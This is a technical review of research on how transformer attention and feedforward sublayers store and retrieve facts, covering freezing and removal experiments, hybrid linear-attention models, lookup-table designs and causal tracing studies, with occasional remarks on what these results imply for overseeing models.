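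Removal experiments measure how much a trained model's performance on a particular set of tests depends on a component. This makes them useful for compression, where developers know roughly what they want the smaller model to do. Oversight is harder, because existing tests may not bring out the behaviour that matters most, and the layers that produce it could then look dispensable.

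## Training models with a sublayer frozen, removed or replaced

Deleting layers from a trained model shows how much that model relies on them, while training a model without them shows whether the other parts can learn to do the same work. The two results can differ greatly, as they did for the text-embedding models that had 16 attention layers removed.

Retraining shows whether another model can work without certain parts. This doesn't help overseers much, because they need to know which parts the model they are overseeing relies on. But retraining is the better test of what each kind of sublayer can do at all, because the rest of the model can learn to compensate.

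### Freezing weights at their random starting values

A model's weights start out random, and training adjusts them. In one set of experiments, researchers froze some of the weights at their starting values, trained the rest, and compared four versions of a small transformer.

| Version | Retrieval accuracy | Memorisation (bits per parameter) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, everything trained | 100% | 2.98 |
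| Queries and keys frozen | 97.01% | 2.25 |
| Feedforward blocks frozen | 100% | 1.13 |
| Attention weights random and fixed | 11.24% | 2.18 |

In the retrieval task, for example, if the token 256 follows the token 83 early in a sequence, the model has to produce 256 when 83 appears again. Induction heads perform this kind of retrieval, and the model can learn it without trained feedforward blocks.

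Surprisingly, a model whose query and key matrices are frozen at random values still builds an ordinary induction head. It can do this because attention scores also depend on the vectors in the residual stream. Training can still change those vectors, through the embeddings and the value matrices, until the random matrices pick out the right positions. Given enough heads, one layer of this kind can provably approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on the current and earlier inputs, though the proof gives no upper limit on the number of heads needed.

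The last version in the table is much more restricted. Each head mixes positions using random weights that are the same for every text. The mixing step is therefore a linear function of the input, as in the thought experiment where Elhage and colleagues froze a model's attention patterns. Such a head can't look anything up, and retrieval falls to 11 percent.

Attention has to depend on the input, but its query and key matrices don't have to be trained. In language modelling, freezing them does fairly little harm. On a corpus of educational web text, a standard 12-layer model reached a loss of 3.05 nats and the version with frozen queries and keys reached 3.15, which makes its perplexity about 10 percent higher. Fixed random attention did noticeably worse. The models read only 256 tokens at a time, though, so long-range lookups could have little effect on the results.

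Some tasks don't need attention that depends on the input. The model with fixed random attention learned to add decimal numbers perfectly and did well at judging whether Yelp reviews were positive, probably because sentiment depends mostly on which words a review contains. A good score on such a task is no evidence that a model's input-dependent attention is working or needed.

Memorisation shows the opposite pattern. Freezing the feedforward blocks reduces it from 2.98 bits per parameter to 1.13, while fixing the attention weights at random values only reduces it to 2.18. These figures seem to count only trainable parameters, since the researchers say the random-attention model has slightly more parameters than the frozen-query model because its position embeddings are trainable. If so, each remaining trainable parameter stored less, and the larger drop is not simply due to feedforward blocks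 holding most of the parameters.

Trained queries and keys also help with memorisation, since freezing them reduces the bits memorised per parameter by about a quarter. The researchers conclude that the two sublayers work together, with attention helping to select what the feedforward blocks retrieve. The models had two layers, so the exact shares may well differ in larger ones.

### Building models with fewer attention layers

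Kumar and Srinivasan (2025), in *SHISHULM*, trained small models from the MobileLLM family (125 million to 1.5 billion parameters) without attention in the last layers. Leaving out attention made the models worse, but adding enough feedforward blocks near the top to roughly restore the original parameter count reversed the loss. The table gives validation perplexity after training on 50 billion tokens, with attention in two thirds of the original layers.

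| Model size | All layers have attention | Two thirds have attention | Same, with feedforward blocks shared in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 14.55 | 14.44 | 14.67 |
| 350M | 12.49 | 12.60 | 12.91 |
| 600M | 11.70 | 11.65 | 12.00 |
| 1B | 11.03 | 11.03 | 11.30 |
| 1.5B | 10.67 | 10.54 | 10.75 |

In the last column, each pair of neighbouring attention-free blocks uses the same weights, so the 1.5B model shrinks to 1.3 billion parameters. Perplexity barely rises. Kumar and Srinivasan take this as a sign that the models had done worse mainly for lack of processing steps, not parameters.

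A feedforward block processes each position separately, so the added blocks can't have taken over the job of moving information between tokens. Either the late attention layers were moving little information that mattered, or the earlier ones learned to move that information sooner. Both explanations would fit the earlier finding that late attention layers are the easiest to delete. However, the downstream tests were all short commonsense questions, on which deleting attention layers does the least visible harm.

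Performance dropped significantly when Kumar and Srinivasan kept attention in fewer than about half of the layers, even with the extra feedforward blocks. Other researchers removed all mixing between positions from every layer. Their models still learned some surface statistics but scored close to chance on difficult tests of language understanding.

### Either sublayer can store facts

The freezing experiments suggest that feedforward blocks hold most of what a model memorises. But in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) prove that attention can in principle hold the same facts. Their proof starts with how much a single matrix can store.

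Suppose a model has to learn N arbitrary pairs, each linking an input x to an output f(x). Give every input a random vector eₓ of length 1 and every output a random vector u of length 1, all with d coordinates. The memory is the sum

W = Σₓ u_f(x) eₓᵀ

To look up an input, the model multiplies W by the input's vector eₓ and picks the output whose vector best matches the result. The right output scores about 1, because the dot product of eₓ with itself is about 1. The other N − 1 pairs add interference. Two random vectors in d dimensions have a dot product of roughly 1/√d in size, so a typical unrelated pair contributes about 1/√d × 1/√d = 1/d. These contributions have random signs, so they partly cancel and add up to about √N/d.

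With d = 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, and N = 10,000 pairs, the interference is about 100/768, or 0.13, which is well below 1. The memory works until N gets close to d², about 590,000, a limit Nichani and colleagues prove up to logarithmic factors. They also show that the capacity would be only d, or 768, if all the input vectors were at right angles to one another. Letting the vectors overlap slightly makes room for the additional pairs.

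A sublayer can be perfectly linear and still contain a great deal that an overseer might want to know about. W is a linear map, so a linear substitute would fit it with an R² of 1, but it could hold hundreds of thousands of arbitrary facts. This weakens the case for letting oversight skip whatever a linear map reproduces.

A feedforward block can also store pairs, and the number it can store grows in proportion to its parameter count. So can attention, because the value and output matrices that a head uses for copying can serve as a memory like W. To compare the two, Nichani and colleagues designed a task that hides a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and requires the model to give the matching answer.

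Suppose a model must store a million facts, one for each pairing of 10,000 people with 100 relations such as "birthplace", and no relation has more than 100 possible answers. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the attention heads need a total width of at least 10,000 + 100 to pick the person and the relation out of the noise, whether or not the model has a feedforward block. A feedforward block with about a million parameters can store the facts. Without the block, attention can store them if the model's vectors have at least 100 coordinates, and the attention parameters then also come to about 10,100 × 100, or a million. Either sublayer can therefore store the facts, but attention has to find the relevant tokens in both cases.

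*Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre, 2025) proves a weaker guarantee that covers more cases. One attention layer with H heads of width d_h, in a model of width d, can memorise at least H·d_h + d associations between a sequence and its next token, for sequences of any length. A layer with GPT-2's dimensions can therefore memorise at least 12 × 64 + 768 = 1,536. That is very few for a sublayer with over two million parameters, but the guarantee holds for any set of associations. In the paper's experiments with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, trained attention layers memorised more than the bound guarantees, and the number memorised grew with the square of the head width.

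These proofs show what is possible, but not what training produces. Nichani and colleagues did analyse training for one simplified attention head, and found that it learns in stages. In the first, which they call the "hallucination" stage, the head uses only the relation, so for a question about a country's capital, its prediction is spread over capitals in general. The head learns to link the answer to the particular subject later.

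### Swapping feedforward weights between training stages

Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, tested where trained models store memorised content. They trained transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, with some sequences repeated far more often than others. The bits have no pattern, so a model can predict them only by remembering them.

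After 40,000 training steps, Nguyen and colleagues replaced all the sequences with new ones and trained for another 40,000. The one-layer models learned the second set and forgot the first. The researchers then combined the final attention weights with the feedforward weights saved just before the switch, and tested this hybrid on the first set without further training. It scored above chance. The saved feedforward weights therefore held information specific to the first set, and the hybrid could still use it even though its attention weights had since been trained on other data.

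However, scoring above chance is a weak standard, and the swap doesn't rule out that the old attention weights also held some of the memories. Testing the reverse hybrid, with old attention weights and new feedforward weights, would be a good way to find out.

Other measurements in the same models support this division of labour. Nguyen and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell which of 1,000 unfamiliar sequences a model was reading. Its accuracy using the attention output was above 80 percent early in training and kept improving. Its accuracy using the feedforward output stayed well below 50 percent and later fell. Attention seems to learn a general way of identifying a sequence, while the feedforward block learns what comes next in particular sequences. The general method carries over to new data, which may be why the models learned the second set faster than the first. The largest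 one-layer model, with 57 million parameters, memorised some new sequences after seeing them once.

Random sequences also show that "predictable" can mean predictable by a small substitute or by a simple one of any size. Each attention head in one of these models specialises in certain fixed positions, so a simple substitute might well reproduce it. No small substitute could reproduce the feedforward block, because random bits can't be compressed, but a lookup table containing the same sequences would predict the block's output easily. The block uses its information in a simple way and is hard to approximate only because it contains so much of it.

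Answering real questions usually requires both the attention and feedforward sublayers. In *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?". The model must infer from the examples that the relation is nationality, then recall Curie's. The researchers built a feedforward block that already contained all the facts, froze it, and trained only the part of attention that depends on token positions. In their experiments, eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy, and models with pretrained feedforward blocks learned similar attention patterns.

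Training the model to name the relation before answering made the task easier. Still, the result suggests that a very small change to attention can alter what a model does with its knowledge while the feedforward weights stay the same. Someone who checked only the feedforward sublayers, where the facts are stored, would miss that change.

### What hybrid models keep

Companies that build large models also run a version of this experiment, with far more compute. Their main aim is to reduce costs. Ordinary attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so its compute grows with the square of the text's length, and the model must store a key and a value for every token it has read. In many recent models, companies have therefore replaced most of the attention layers with alternatives that need less compute or memory.

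One replacement is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *Stuck on "A"* (2026), which converts a small Qwen model to this design, gives the rule that each head follows:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ · Diag(αₜ) · (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜ kₜᵀ

oₜ = Sₜ qₜ

k, v and q are the key, value and query at token t, and o is the output. S is a fixed-size matrix that works much like the memory W above, except that the model writes to it while reading a text instead of during training. The numbers in α control how quickly old content fades, and β controls how strongly the head writes. With no fading, β = 1 and a key of length 1, the middle term erases whatever was stored under that key and the last term stores the new value, so looking up the same key then returns exactly v.

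In the converted model, S holds 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per head, however long the text is. An ordinary head with keys and values of the same width stores 256 numbers per token, so it holds more than S after 64 tokens. S therefore needs far less memory on a long document, but it has to discard information. At the start of the conversion, a typical channel loses half of what it holds within about six tokens.

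No large developer in these comparisons drops full attention completely. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear has about three KDA (linear attention) layers for each full-attention layer and ends with a full-attention layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 repeats a pattern of three linear layers and one full-attention layer, so its largest version has full attention in 15 of its 60 mixing layers. Nvidia's Nemotron-H uses full attention more sparsely and spaces it less regularly. *DASC* (2026) reports that Kimi-K3 has 69 KDA layers with 96 heads each, so the design is not confined to small models.

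Models keep some full attention mostly for retrieval. Models built only from recurrent layers like these still lag on tasks that require finding something in a long text or learning from examples in the prompt, according to *Multi-Mixer Models*. Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (2023) provided an early measurement by comparing RWKV, a recurrent model, with an attention model at about seven billion parameters. The test was essentially the one that fixed random attention failed. It paired tokens at random and showed each pair exactly twice, so a model could complete the second occurrence only by recalling the first. The gap between the two models grew with the number of pairs to recall.

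These designs show that many layers can work with a small, lossy memory of the text, provided that a few others have access to all of it. They don't show that three quarters of attention is predictable, because the linear layers still use the context and change what they store depending on the input. The designs also leave the feedforward sublayers in place.

The designs also reveal little about which models are easiest to oversee. A full-attention head gives a weight to each earlier token, and a researcher can read those weights directly. A KDA head blends all the earlier tokens into one matrix, so a researcher has to reconstruct which tokens its output came from. Developers accept this because the layers take little compute and the models still score well on benchmarks.

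### MiniMax's return to full attention

Benchmark scores can stay high for the wrong reasons. MiniMax built its M1 model on a hybrid of full attention and "lightning attention", a linear variant. Chen and colleagues (2025) presented M1, which supports a million tokens of context, as especially suitable for long inputs and extended reasoning. MiniMax returned to full attention for its next model, M2, which uses it in all 62 layers (Raschka, *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes*).

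MiniMax's *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* explains the reversal. When the company developed the first hybrid, the design looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, and the company saw the same result in its own small-scale models. At a larger scale, the hybrid had "clear deficits in complex, multi-hop reasoning tasks", meaning tasks that require combining several pieces of information. The company built new metrics for this weakness only after noticing it.

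Researchers saw a similar pattern when they deleted attention layers from finished models. Multiple-choice scores hardly changed, but performance on longer tasks fell. MiniMax's result is stronger evidence in one respect, because the deficit appeared even though the hybrids' other layers had been able to adapt during training.

MiniMax also tried to keep full attention only where it was needed. According to the technical blog tscholak, the company looked for the critical heads, such as retrieval and induction heads, and converted the rest, but could not reliably identify all the critical ones. This second-hand account of an unsuccessful attempt doesn't prove that the task is impossible. But it is discouraging for the oversight proposal, which depends on solving much the same problem, because MiniMax had full access to the model and a strong commercial reason to find the heads that could not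 be replaced by a substitute that takes less compute.

M2 didn't settle the matter for the industry, since Moonshot and Alibaba use newer linear layers in very large models. The weakness that MiniMax found may have been specific to lightning attention or to MiniMax's training. VentureBeat reported that MiniMax turned to sparse attention for its M3 series. In sparse attention, each token attends to a selected part of the context, so the head can still look up exact earlier tokens.

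### Lookup tables for fixed phrases

Developers have also been replacing parts of the feedforward computation. In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), from DeepSeek and Peking University, replace some of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model with a lookup table called Engram.

The table lookup depends only on the last two or three tokens. When a model reaches the end of "Princess of Wales", Engram converts the phrase into an index, fetches the vector stored there, and adds it to the residual stream. In an ordinary model, early layers have to assemble such phrases step by step. Cheng and colleagues cite an example in which a model needed about six layers to get from "Wales" to Diana, Princess of Wales.

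A fixed table can't tell whether the phrase fits the context, so a gate decides how much of the vector to let through:

α = σ( norm(h) · norm(k) / √d )

Here h is the current vector in the residual stream, k is a key computed from the stored vector, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If h and k match poorly, α is close to zero and the lookup has almost no effect. The local tokens determine the stored vector, but how strongly the model uses it still depends on all the context that attention has added to h.

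Cheng and colleagues then varied how they split the inactive parameters, those a model stores but doesn't use for a given token, between the experts and the table. They held the total number of parameters and the compute per token constant. The loss was lowest when the table got 20 to 25 percent of the inactive parameters. In models with about 10 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with no table to 1.7109. A model with about 60 percent in the table was still as good as one with experts only, but performance got worse when the table's share was larger than that.

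The result shows that experts had been using a sizeable part of their capacity for something a table could do at least as well. But these percentages don't measure the share of feedforward computation that depends only on local tokens. A table stores information very efficiently, so it can be worth including even if it does little of the computation.

The table below compares two models with 27 billion parameters, trained on the same data.

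| Test | Experts only | Experts and Engram |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| MMLU | 57.4 | 60.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 |
| MATH | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Finding several hidden items in a long text | 84.2 | 97.0 |

The gain on TriviaQA is among the smallest, although a memory for phrases might be expected to help most with facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that the table does routine work the early layers would otherwise do, which leaves more layers for reasoning and more attention for distant text. In support, they found that the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resemble those at about layer 12 of the comparison model.

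With the table switched off, the finished model kept only 29 percent of its score on TriviaQA, but 93 percent on a reading-comprehension test where the answer is in the passage. A model trained without a table answers nearly as many TriviaQA questions as the intact model. The facts went into the table because it was there, and without it they would have gone into the experts. The removal result alone would therefore have wrongly suggested that factual recall requires the table.

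### Feedforward blocks that see only one token

Apple researchers took this idea to its limit. Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryLLM*, trained models in which the feedforward blocks never see the context at all. Each layer computes

X_(L+1) = X_L + Attn(X_L) + FFN_L(X₀)

where X_L is the residual stream at layer L and X₀ is the original token embedding. A block's output for "bank" is therefore the same in every text, whether the text is about rivers or money. After training, the researchers can compute every output once, store the results and discard the blocks.

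They wanted partly to save memory but, unlike most designers, they also wanted feedforward blocks that people can interpret. In a model with 24 layers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the blocks can produce only about 3.1 million different vectors. An auditor could in principle check all of them, which nobody can do for an ordinary block. Tokens with similar meanings also tend to use the same parts of a block, and personal names, places and punctuation form recognisable groups.

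This worsens performance. The table gives perplexity on web text after training on 50 billion tokens. The count of "active" parameters excludes the feedforward weights that a lookup table can replace.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 737M | 737M | 19.7 |
| MemoryLLM | 1,208M | 402M | 20.9 |
| MemoryLLM | 737M | 245M | 22.1 |
| Standard | 265M | 265M | 23.2 |

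Cutting the feedforward blocks off from the context raises perplexity by 12 percent at the same total size. That loss is real but small for such a drastic restriction, and the design does better than an ordinary one with the same number of active parameters. Attention had adapted to being the only part that handles context, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary feedforward blocks mostly ignore the context.

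To see what the blocks contribute, Jaiswal and colleagues scaled down their output in a trained model with a billion parameters. Halving the output reduced accuracy by 70 percent on LAMBADA and by 39 percent on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, but by no more than 11 percent on four tests that they class as reasoning. They conclude that the blocks matter more for recall. However, two of the reasoning tests had little room to fall, which weakens their evidence. The intact model scored 52 percent on Winogrande, where guessing gives 50, and 62 percent on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. LAMBADA is also an odd test of recall, since it asks for the last word of a passage that the model has just read.

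A compromise version, Flex-MemoryLLM, recovers most of the lost performance. It moves some of the feedforward parameters into a smaller module that reads the residual stream, and keeps the rest as a context-free table. With three eighths of the parameters in the new module, the billion-parameter model closely matches a standard one. Jaiswal and colleagues call this module linear, which would make the whole block a linear function of the context plus a table for the current token. But the best version gives the module three times as many parameters as a single linear map would need, so its performance isn't clear evidence that a linear map is enough.

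In MemoryLLM, unlike most models, the first premise of the oversight argument holds exactly. A table reproduces its feedforward blocks without error on any input, including one chosen by an attacker, and everything that depends on context has to pass through attention. In a standard transformer, the feedforward blocks take attention's output as input, so a check on attention alone would miss what they compute from it.

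## Tracing where facts are recalled

Researchers use causal tracing to try to find out which sublayer an ordinary model uses to answer a particular question. They damage the model's input, restore one internal state at a time, and see which restorations bring back the right answer. They have mostly used it on simple facts, because these have a single correct answer whose probability is easy to measure.

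Feedforward blocks and attention both contribute to recalling facts, and how much each contributes varies with the model and the method. Many researchers have concluded from this work that feedforward blocks store a model's facts. There is good evidence for some version of this claim, but attention plays a larger role than it implies.

### One prompt, three runs

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should continue with "Seattle". They run each prompt three times:

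- In the clean run, they save the model's internal states at every layer and position.
- In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
- In the restored run, they add the same noise but overwrite one internal state with its saved clean value. Everything after that state runs normally.

They then compare the probabilities of the right answer:

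total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Suppose "Seattle" has a probability of 0.60 in the clean run, 0.10 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.50 and the indirect effect is 0.25, so restoring this one state recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

A large indirect effect means the restored state contains useful information about the subject. The sublayer that wrote the state may have retrieved that information from its own weights or only passed it on from another position.

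### A thousand facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts that the model knew. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0 percent in the clean run and 8.5 percent in the corrupted run. The table gives the average indirect effects in percentage points.

| Restored outputs | Position | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward, around layer 17 | Last token of the subject | 6.6 |
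| Attention | Last token of the subject | 1.6 |
| Attention, around layer 32 | Last token of the prompt | 8.0 |

Feedforward blocks have about four times as large an effect as attention at the last token of the subject. People usually cite this comparison, but it applies only to that position. The largest effect in the table is from attention at the end of the prompt.

Each effect also comes from restoring about ten neighbouring layers together. When Meng and colleagues restored a single attention or feedforward output, the effect was generally negligible. Even restoring ten feedforward blocks recovered only about a third of the lost probability on average, so the result doesn't identify a single block that stores a fact.

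Some individual cases also differ from the average pattern. For a question about who made Windows Media Player, the important feedforward computation happened at "Windows" rather than at the last token of the name. When the prompt asked where Madame de Montesson had died, the title "Madame" had the largest effect. The model may have inferred a French city from the French title, in which case the trace reflects that inference rather than a stored fact about her.

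### Cutting the feedforward or attention paths

Suppose restoring an early state at "Needle" brings back "Seattle". Later feedforward blocks at that position may have used the restored state to look up the city, or attention may have carried that state directly to the end of the prompt. Meng and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities by cutting one of the paths.

They first recorded each feedforward block's output at the subject's last token in the corrupted run. They then restored a state at that token as before, but fixed the outputs of the later feedforward blocks there to the recorded values. If restoring the state still makes the correct answer more likely, that effect doesn't depend on those blocks.

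The effect disappeared for states in the lowest layers but hardly changed for states in higher layers. The feedforward blocks in between therefore seem to turn the subject's name into something that later layers can use. Cutting attention in the same way produced no similar pattern. This experiment gives stronger evidence of the feedforward blocks' role than the original trace, because it tests whether the information has to pass through them.

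Meng and colleagues also ran the trace without cuts on GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). They found the same two sites, though early attention at the subject's last token was more prominent than in GPT-2. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) later repeated the cutting test on GPT-J and 16 other models. In every model family, cutting the early feedforward blocks greatly reduced the effect of restoring a state.

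### From the subject to the answer

Causal tracing identifies hidden states that affect a model's answer but reveals little about what they contain. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) tried to identify the steps that lead from the subject in a prompt to the answer. They used about 1,200 prompts for each of two models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. One example is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model continues with "Apple".

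In their account, the model first adds related information to its representation of the subject. They converted the vector at the subject's last token into a ranking of vocabulary tokens and counted how many of the top 50 were related to the subject, using Wikipedia paragraphs to judge relatedness. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly half. Setting ten consecutive early feedforward outputs to zero reduced this share by about 88 percent, while doing the same to attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 percent.

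The model then has to select the attribute that fits the prompt. Geva and colleagues stopped the last position from attending to the words outside the subject, for a few layers at a time. The largest resulting drop in the answer's probability was 35 to 45 percent. Blocking attention to the subject reduced the probability by up to 60 percent, and the largest drop came from blocking later layers. So attention brings the relation ("is owned by") to the last position before it brings information about the subject.

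Finally, attention extracts the answer. For 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, the final answer was the top token in at least one attention sublayer's output at the last position, compared with 31.3 percent for feedforward blocks. When attention extracted an answer, that answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than copy the most prominent attribute. Extraction also depends on the enriched subject. When Geva and colleagues gave the heads the subject's vectors from early layers instead, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

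Attention weights also seem to hold some of the associations. For 30.2 percent of the extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3 percent in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose value and output matrices alone linked one of the subject's tokens to the answer. In GPT-2, these links were spread over 150 heads. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that facts are stored only in feedforward weights.

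The 88 percent figure may exaggerate how much of the enrichment the feedforward blocks do, because setting an output to zero can do damage beyond removing its information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) compared replacing a component's output with zero to replacing it with the least harmful constant they could find, using a name-completion task in the smallest GPT-2. For the median component, the constant did only 11 percent of the damage that zero did. The contrast between feedforward blocks and attention is still informative because Geva and colleagues treated both the same way, but setting outputs to zero may not harm both equally.

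### Answers that add up

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) found that, at least in Pythia-2.8B, several components independently raise the answer's score, rather than passing the fact from one to the next as the three steps might suggest. They multiplied each component's output by the model's final matrix to see which tokens' scores it directly raised. They also split each attention head's contribution according to whether it came from the subject or the relation.

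For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", they describe four kinds of contribution at the last position:

- Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and promote things associated with it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads attend to "country" and promote many countries, whatever the subject is.
- Mixed heads attend to both.
- The feedforward blocks also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

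Suppose the subject heads add 3 points each to "Italy" and "Rome", and the relation heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" has the highest total, with 5 points against 3 for "Rome" and 2 for "Spain", even though neither group of heads could have singled it out on its own.

This also explains why some subject heads promote "basketball" even when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country. This doesn't change the model's answer because other components don't promote "basketball", so its total score stays too low.

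The contributions of the relation heads and the final feedforward blocks should be easy to predict, because these components promote nearly the same tokens for every subject. A substitute given only the relation could reproduce much of their direct effect, but not the effect of the subject heads. An overseer who ignored the predictable components would still misread how the model chose its answer.

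Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted the model as correct if the answer was among its top ten tokens. Their method measures only direct contributions to the output, so it does not count the effect of an early feedforward block that enriches the subject representation a later head uses. They report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models, which would make those heads harder to predict.

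### Replacing the noise with a constant

Random noise does more than hide the subject. It can make a name look like a different name, or like nothing the model has ever read, and later layers may then produce nonsense. Li and Janson call this "spoofing". They try to minimise it by replacing a component with the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the constant a that minimises E[ L( M(x, a), M(x) ) ]

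Here M(x) is the model's normal output for input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component set to a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over inputs. Because a* is the same for every input, it contains no information about any particular prompt.

To trace facts, Li and Janson replaced the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. They then restored outputs in GPT-2 XL, five layers at a time. The table gives the share of the lost probability that this recovered, whereas Meng and colleagues report percentage points.

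| Restored outputs | Gaussian noise | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| Attention at the prompt's last token, best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Attention at the prompt's last token, windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Feedforward at all of the subject's tokens | 33.8% | 35.2% |
| Feedforward at the subject's last token only | 19.3% | 11.1% |

When the subject is hidden with noise, restoring feedforward outputs over the whole subject recovers more than restoring any window of attention layers at the end of the prompt, but the order reverses when the constant is used instead. The method of hiding the subject can therefore change which sublayer looks more important for recalling facts.

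With the constant, the best attention window covers layers 30 to 34. Restoring attention layer 30, 32 or 34 alone recovers more than 8 percent of the lost probability, whereas Meng and colleagues found negligible effects for single layers. The results with the constant also weaken the case that the subject's last token is special, because restoring feedforward outputs there recovers less than a third as much as restoring them at every subject token.

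Li and Janson trained a separate constant for each component they tested, choosing the one that worked best when that component was restored. This could have inflated some of the effects, but it didn't inflate all of them, since the scores for the middle attention layers fell. They also trained the constants on 60 percent of the prompts and tested them on the rest.

The same approach roughly shows where attention stops mattering. Li and Janson replaced every attention output at the last position after a chosen layer with a trained constant, but left the feedforward blocks intact. From about layer 35 of GPT-2 XL, this barely changed the model's predictions, with a loss below 0.01. A linear map that replaced all the remaining layers, including the feedforward blocks, did worse from every starting layer. This fits the other evidence that late attention is easy to replace. But the layers that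 extract facts come just before layer 35, so starting the replacement slightly earlier would remove much of the model's ability to recall facts.

### Early attention in Qwen models

Most of these results come from older GPT-style models. Choe and colleagues traced 100 facts in each of 17 models, including several from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. In most GPT and Llama models, early feedforward blocks had the larger effects at the subject's last token, as in the original study. In Qwen2.5 models, and in versions that DeepSeek trained further, early attention had unusually large effects.

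Choe and colleagues then cut the layers where the effects were most concentrated. The table gives the percentage by which the indirect effect fell.

| Model | Attention cut | Feedforward cut |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

In Qwen, restoring early attention helps a lot but cutting it has almost no effect, so the two tests conflict. To resolve this, Choe and colleagues removed the outputs of five consecutive layers and measured how many of the subject's attributes the model could still produce. Removing early attention substantially reduced that number in Qwen. They conclude that Qwen stores many of its facts in early attention, and that the cutting test doesn't detect this because information can get around a blocked attention layer.

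All three results would fit a simpler explanation, in which early attention assembles the subject's name and feedforward blocks supply the facts. At "Needle", early attention has to bring in "Space" before the model can identify the subject. Restoring that attention output restores the full name, which the feedforward blocks can then use to look up the city. Removing it leaves them with only part of the name. But the cutting test starts by restoring a state that may already contain the full name, so cutting attention afterwards changes little.

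Choe and colleagues suggest that the way Qwen splits subjects into tokens may be part of the cause. Repeating the tests with single-token subjects would help check this, because the model would not have to assemble a name from several tokens.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also finds early attention effects in Qwen, but describes them as secondary to an early feedforward site. Two of the four models traced are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. All four have the early feedforward site and the late attention site. The feedforward peak is weaker in the diffusion models, which suggests they spread recall over more of the network.

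The split between model families has exceptions too. Early attention also had large effects in GPT-2 Large. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing early attention clearly reduced the attributes the model could produce, even though restoring it had no clear effect. With 100 facts per model, some of these exceptions may be noise, but anyone using a rule about which sublayer to watch would have to check it on each new model.

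### One expert or several

In a mixture-of-experts model, locating the feedforward sublayer where a fact is recalled doesn't show which of its experts mattered. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, using Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128 experts per token in each layer, and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8. They measured how much higher the right answer's logit was than a wrong answer's. For the location of a road in Virginia, for example, they compared "Virginia" with "Milan".

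Lu and colleagues used 128 facts to choose a layer and an expert in each model, then tested the choice on 128 others. In Qwen3, restoring the whole feedforward sublayer at layer 44 improved the right answer's lead by 0.90. Restoring only the contribution of expert 69 improved it by 0.46, about half as much. When they substituted the same expert's contribution from a different fact, the improvement disappeared. The expert's contribution was therefore specific to the fact, though it never made the right answer the model's top prediction.

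In Mixtral, the selected expert did worse than the other active expert. The two together did better than random pairs, so the useful contribution seems to come from the pair. A researcher who built a substitute for each expert separately might learn something useful about Qwen3 but miss this joint contribution in Mixtral.

Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last position of the prompt, where earlier studies had found attention extracting the answer. They didn't test the subject's tokens, where feedforward blocks seem to have most of their effect. An expert at the last position could be amplifying an answer that attention has already extracted, and Lu and colleagues say their results don't identify where knowledge is stored. They also held the router's choices fixed, so the results don't show what would happen if the model could send the token to a different expert.

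### Several routes to the same fact

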